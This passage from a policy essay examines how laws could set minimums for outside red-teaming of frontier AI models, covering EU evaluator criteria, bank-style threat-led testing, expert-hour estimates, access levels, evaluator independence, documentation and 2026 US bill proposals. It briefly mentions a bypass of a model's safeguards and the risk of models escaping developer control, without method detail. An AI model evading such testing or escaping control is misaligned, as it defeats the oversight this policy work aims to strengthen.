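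The office chose 20 organisations, and experts from 19 took part online on 15 July. The office presented a proposal for requirements and explained that it wanted to develop a system for scoring evaluators, and to tell the public about at least parts of it. European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which accompanied the workshop report on 21 October, describes two groups of criteria:

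- **Qualification.** Evaluators should have expertise in the field of the risk and the skills needed to evaluate a model for it.
- **Independence.** They should be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence.

The participants were positive overall but had questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying how scoring would work and how to score financial and management independence. The office replied at the workshop and in the report, which gives its current views and may change as the field develops.

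Financial independence would be hard to score because developers usually pay for the tests they commission. Counting any payment as influence would disqualify nearly every commercial evaluator, but ignoring payment would let a firm count as "independent" while getting nearly all its income from one developer. A score can at least reflect the difference between a contractor that gets 5% of its income from a developer and one that gets 80%. That difference is hard to determine now because system cards rarely disclose such financial relationships.

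Scoring could also narrow the exception for providers that cannot find a suitable evaluator. If the AI Office had given high scores to six biology evaluators, a provider that approached none of them would struggle to argue that it had searched properly. But a few highly rated firms might then test every frontier model, which would make shared blind spots more likely. New evaluators might also find it hard to get the experience they need for a good score.

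What an exercise finds depends on the evaluators' time and access to the model as well as their skill. Ten excellent virologists with four days and a heavily filtered model may find less than three good ones with a month and a helpful-only version. A score for the evaluator would therefore have to be used together with the Code's rules on time and access, both of which the provider controls.

The office is already looking at a more intensive form of testing. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announces a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems and staff over an extended period. How long evaluators should stay, which internal records they should see and what they may publish are still open questions.

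### Disclosure in California and attack tests at banks

Law can also affect testing without setting a standard for it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly requires large frontier developers to disclose what they do. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which third parties took part. A developer whose outside testers had two days could comply by describing their involvement accurately. The law makes it riskier to exaggerate a test, whereas the EU's Code also tries to influence the test's quality.

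The closest precedent for a binding test by experts comes from banking. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial regulators require certain important firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing. Testers study who is likely to attack a particular bank and how, then imitate those attackers against its live systems, usually without the defending staff knowing. TIBER-EU, a framework from the European Central Bank and national central banks, describes how to run such a test. DORA's detailed rules set minimum levels of experience for the testers and a minimum length for the attack phase, so legislators can evidently set minimums for a method that depends on skilled people improvising.

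DORA also gives the supervisor a role that Appendix 3 does not give the AI Office. The supervisor must validate the scope of a bank's test, so the bank cannot leave out its weakest system. After the test, the supervisor confirms that the bank carried it out as required. Under a similar rule for AI, the AI Office would review the threat scenarios before the experts started work, which would address providers' choosing an undemanding attacker. AI tests could also draw on intelligence about real attackers, as bank tests do, although there is much less of it for AI-assisted biological attacks than for bank hacking.

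Tests of frontier models can only partly copy the secrecy of bank tests. Testers need the developer to give them special versions of the model and switch off filters, so the developer has to know about the testing. A separate exercise on the public product could still be secret, and would show whether the developer notices and bans someone who behaves like an attacker.

The timing also differs. A bank goes through this kind of test every few years and remains recognisably the same bank, although its systems change. A frontier developer may release several models in a year, each with new abilities, so a three-year-old test would cover a model that hardly anyone still uses. A bank's testers also usually know whether they reached their target system. Biologists testing a model often have no such check, so a rule for AI would have to cover how experts judge the answers as well as how long they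 spend getting them.

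## What a legal minimum could contain

The EU's Code gives 20 business days only as an example and leaves team size to the provider. A legislature that wanted to go further could write each requirement in one of three ways. It could set a number, like a speed limit, which is easy to check but may be wrong. It could state a principle, like a duty to drive with due care, which fits more situations but is open to dispute. Or it could set a default and require any provider that departs from it to explain why in writing. The best choice depends mostly on how much anyone knows about the requirement.

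### Expertise and team size

A developer can follow most of the existing guidance on biological hazards without having a biologist question the model. The Code requires only that someone on the team know the hazard, and in Ofcom's hypothetical team the specialist did not take part in the attacks. A law could set a fixed rule that someone with professional knowledge of the hazard must question the model and someone with such knowledge must judge its answers. "Professional knowledge" would have to remain a general principle rather than a fixed requirement such as a degree, since people can have relevant experience without one.

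The main objection to requiring specialists is that nobody has shown how much they add. That is a good reason not to demand a doctorate or ten years' experience, but a test should still include at least one specialist, because the developer's conclusion usually depends on someone noticing that a plausible answer is wrong. For loss of control, which has no established profession, the law could accept a record of testing models and have the developer explain its choice of testers.

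A minimum team size is harder to set, because ten weak testers may find less than three good ones. Requiring at least two specialists per hazard could still reveal when experts disagree. The three chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 disagreed sharply, which showed readers that the ratings were uncertain. A single chemist would have given one confident answer that depended on whom Anthropic happened to ask. Two would work better as a default than as an absolute rule, because a developer may be unable to find a second specialist in a very narrow field. A developer that found only one would explain this and treat the result as less certain.

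### Expert-hours

Three specialists who test a model for 20 eight-hour days put in 480 expert-hours, four times as many as in five days. In the earlier example, specialists find the flaw on average once per 200 expert-hours, so the extra work lowers the chance of missing it from about 55 percent to 9 percent.

The benefit of the longer test depends heavily on how hard the flaw is to find.

| Average time to find the flaw | Chance of missing it in 120 hours | Chance of missing it in 480 hours | Difference |
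|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 9% | Less than 0.01% | 9 points |
| 200 hours | 55% | 9% | 46 points |
| 1,000 hours | 89% | 62% | 27 points |
| 5,000 hours | 98% | 91% | 7 points |

The example favors the longer test. The difference is largest, at about 47 points, for a flaw that takes around 260 hours to find. A week is usually enough to find much easier flaws, and even a month is usually too short to find much harder ones.

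Nobody knows the real rate, partly because testers can time only the flaws they find. An average taken from known cases leaves out the flaws every team has missed, so it would make flaws look easier to find than they are. The rate also changes with the model, the team and each round of fixes, and developers seldom publish how long a finding took. A law could start to fill this gap by requiring testers to log how many hours they had worked when they made each finding. The log should list hours spent with the model separately from hours spent on preparation and analysis.

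Some in the industry oppose fixed quantities of work. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, criticised a proposal that providers commit a specific percentage of engineering hours. It argued that this would lock in current approaches when companies should be developing better techniques and automating work such as red-teaming. The argument is persuasive against a percentage, which is unrelated to how dangerous a model is and which a company could meet with busywork.

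This argument is less persuasive against a default number of expert-hours, because a developer could use fewer specialists if it showed that its software had found everything its specialists found. But whoever chose the default would have to admit that 480 hours was a reasonable guess, and revise it once there were logs to measure how long findings take.

### Access to the model

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts, which are what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the output. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets testers train it further on their own data. White-box access lets them see and change its internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues combine these into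 three levels and match each to a standard in the Code.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the Code | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, the model's written reasoning and filters that testers can switch off | Minimal, such as the standing instructions and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice | Minor updates, low-risk models |
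| 2 | Grey-box, with further training and the filters' responses | Substantial, such as detailed methods for the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| 3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and red-teaming transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

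Even the lowest level is fairly demanding, because it includes the kind of unfiltered version that SecureBio tested. AISI's live view of the filters' decisions on GPT-5.6 belongs to level 2.

The time column fits the scheme less well. Best practice under the Code depends on what providers accept, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week, and Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days. They based their 20-day figure on the Code's text, not on company practice. If practice alone set the standard, a week might qualify. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they had only public information about access and that people can reasonably interpret the Code differently.

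A legal minimum could always require developers to give specialists who test for severe misuse a version of the model without refusals or filters. It could also require level 2 access by default for any model that is much more capable than its predecessor, and a developer that offered less would have to explain why. Requiring level 3 would be premature, because outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model when Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026.

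Security is the most serious objection. Access could lead to leaks, a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan an attack, and a competitor could learn details of a model's design from its word probabilities. The industry submission argued that giving outside evaluators sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond the norms of the time. It called for the Code to recognise other approaches after release, such as outside research and bug bounties.

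Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can keep the model on their own servers, give testers accounts that expire, log what they do and bind them to confidentiality, as companies in other industries already do with auditors. They consider level 2 clearly achievable. These measures reduce the risk of a leak but don't remove it. But the alternatives in the submission have a bigger gap, because a bounty on the released product cannot show before release what the model could do if somebody bypassed its filters.

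The value of access also depends on time. Testers with a week can make little use of a thousand pages of internal reports. Deeper access can partly make up for a short test, because testers who can see the model's word probabilities need fewer samples to estimate how often it would give a dangerous answer.

### Independence

Outside testing has wide support among experts. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) surveyed 76 experts about independent audits of models before release. Between 62 and 87 percent agreed that these would effectively reduce risk, depending on the type of risk, and 98 percent thought them technically feasible. Only six respondents (7.9 percent) worked in industry. The survey also assumed that companies would carry out the measures well under competent regulators, so it is better evidence that experts support the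 idea than that any particular audit works.

A law could require at least one outside evaluator and treat independence as a principle. Anthropic (2026) proposed roughly this in its June *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations mainly for the US government. The proposal would give large developers six months from a law's enactment to start engaging at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see unredacted risk reports, publish a review, and generally be free to publish anything not confidential.

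The phrase "no financial interest" is ambiguous because an evaluator that owns no shares in a developer still has an interest in being hired again. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may shop around for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Developers or governments could also pay into a common fund. Random assignment looks like the most effective of these ideas because evaluators would no longer get more work by being lenient. Each evaluator would have to be chosen from those with expertise in the relevant hazard, or a nuclear specialist could end up testing for biological risks.

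In practice, there may not be enough good evaluators, and Anthropic agrees that no mature market for them exists. But the market will probably not mature until someone is required to hire them.

### Documentation, and why testing stopped

Documentation is the element best suited to a fixed list, because a regulator can't check hours that nobody recorded. For each exercise, the list could include the model version, the testers' access, expertise, experience, hours and instructions, the number of attempts, and who judged the answers and how. A law could require these records even if no one knows how many virologists are enough. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, similarly proposes that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, to repeat it.

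A legal minimum could also require providers to report when and why they stopped testing. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which providers have to make judgement calls, including when to stop testing. Providers would have to record each decision and the principles behind it, but could decide as they liked.

A legal minimum could require developers to report why each red-teaming exercise ended. One team may stop because it has used its planned hours, another because it has found nothing new for a week, and another because the launch is the next day, yet a system card might describe all three exercises as "extensive expert testing". A developer could write "we completed our plan" every time, so the law could also require a dated plan before the exercise starts, much as medical researchers register a trial in advance. The plan could still be too short,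 but the developer could not shorten it later without leaving a record of the change.

Detailed records can also expose hazardous information. The industry submission cited this risk and trade secrets as reasons to limit the Code's documentation rules, although its examples concerned model training, not testing. A law could require a full record for the regulator and a shorter one for the public. Anthropic proposes that developers note what kind of information they redacted and that the outside evaluator review whether the redactions were appropriate. A regulator's archive of dangerous transcripts would attract thieves, so the developer could keep the most hazardous material and let inspectors read it on site.

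### A duty to act on findings

A developer can run an excellent red-teaming exercise and then release the model unchanged. A law could therefore require it to respond to every serious finding before release by fixing the problem, restricting the model, or explaining in writing why it was going ahead anyway. Where the developer claims to have fixed a problem, the team that found it should be able to test again, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. The team would need time to try variations of the original attack as well as repeat it.

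A duty to respond to findings suits red-teaming better than a duty to fix everything, because people disagree about which findings are serious. Anthropic and the US government reacted very differently to Amazon's bypass of Fable 5. Under a duty to respond, Anthropic could have argued that weaker models could do the same things, and the regulator could have accepted or rejected the argument.

Any such duty gives developers a reason not to look very hard, since every finding could mean work, delay or an awkward letter. The law would therefore also need rules on the quality of the test. Anthropic's list of possible violations includes one for cases where the evaluator did not have "sufficient time and/or access". An agency could act on this without proving that the model was dangerous, for instance by barring the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the problem. The law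 would still need to define "sufficient", which it could do by setting a default number of hours and level of access.

### Objections to any legal floor

One objection to any legal minimum is that it becomes a maximum, because a company that has done what the law requires has less reason to do more. This could well happen at the most careful developers. But outside testers of several frontier models have had much less than 20 business days, so at present a binding minimum would probably lengthen more of these tests than it shortened. Tying the default to a model's capability would also help, since the minimum would rise with each major release.

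A related worry is that legislators would write guesses into law. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. They distinguish problems that lack a consensus from problems where people agree on what to do but fail to do it. There is clearly no consensus on how many expert-hours or how large a team red-teaming needs. Missing documentation looks more like a failure to do what people already agree on, so a statute could specify the records developers must keep and let an agency set and revise the required hours and team size.

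Experts are scarce, but the shortage looks manageable for most risks. If 15 providers each released three models a year that needed a full test, and each test took 480 expert-hours for each of the Code's four main risks, each risk would require 21,600 hours a year, or about 14 specialists working 1,600 hours each. It should be possible to find 14 suitable virologists or security researchers, but it might not be possible to find 14 people who understand illicit nuclear material and are willing to test models full-time. That is another reason to allow explained departures.

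Smaller developers would bear a greater burden relative to their size. At $100 an hour, the rate OpenAI reportedly paid its GPT-4 testers, 480 hours on each of four risks would cost $192,000 per model. At five times that rate, the same work would cost $960,000, not counting engineers and computing. The higher figure is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and about 19% for a start-up with $5 million.

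Anthropic's proposal would therefore cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This protects start-ups, but the danger of a model doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. A small company could release a highly capable model with open weights and not be required to have it tested by outsiders. The EU's presumption depends on computing power alone, so it would cover that company. A public fund for testers' fees would address the cost to small companies without exempting their models.

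Testing also delays releases. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change enough during twenty business days, or four weeks, that the tested version differs from the released one. The law could require retesting only for changes that affect the hazard. It could also let outside testing run alongside the developer's own final checks, to keep the delay under four weeks. The remaining delay would still disadvantage users, especially if the new model was better at finding and fixing security flaws. A legal duty at least imposes the same delay on every covered competitor, whereas a company that waits voluntarily may lose customers.

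### Proposals before lawmakers

In the United States, much of the recent debate concerns proposals by AI developers. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The outline's five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how far AI may improve itself without people, and control of the overall pace of progress.

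The second principle is the most relevant to red-teaming. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that government agencies or third parties they license would carry out "rigorous, mandatory testing" for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, among others. The government could block a model's release, or even a company's internal use of it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A well-defined procedure would guard against arbitrary decisions. Licensing would let the government set standards for testers' expertise and independence, but someone would still have to decide how many hours of testing count as "rigorous".

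The outline is stricter than a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress until *Politico* published it in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

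To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), a court could halt a model for 45 days.

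The critics' most relevant complaint is about the evaluators, who could certify themselves and for whom the Commerce Department could never set standards (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had warned about this evaluator shopping in June, when it suggested ratings, random assignment and possibly licences as remedies.

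Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Like Anthropic's draft, it requires outside evaluators, but it also has standards or licensing for them. He thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. Both bills would override some state laws on frontier AI. That makes the lack of any power to update standards more serious, because states could not fill the gap.

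Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and rejects this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. He accepts that such a bill would be a compromise, but thinks the terms were bad even for a compromise.

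Amodei conceded part of the criticism in a post on 7 December, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He acknowledged that the draft should not have looked like a complete bill and that it overrode state law too broadly. He promised that Anthropic would support all five of his principles, with federal rules serving mainly as a minimum that states could exceed.

OpenAI's proposal from earlier in the year has a similar weakness. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal gives far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on the methods of measurement or the institutions that would assess models. Those last two are roughly the elements discussed above.

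None of this is close to becoming law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas have not been well received outside Anthropic. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but one policy scholar whom Stanton interviewed expected the president to veto any regulation they passed.

Embedded evaluators have progressed further, because developers can admit them without a law. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some, and that a White House accord advocates similar steps across the industry. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. The European Commission is asking experts how evaluators could widen an assessment once it has started, who would settle disputes about doing so, and whether individual evaluators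 should rotate.

Rotating embedded evaluators matters because people who spend a year among a developer's staff may come to share their assumptions. Embedded evaluators could still check what outsiders must now take on trust, such as which version of the model the biologists tested, how many hours they worked, and whether testing ended early to meet a launch date. They would not replace the biologists, because someone who knows exactly how a test was run may not be able to tell whether the model's answers were correct.
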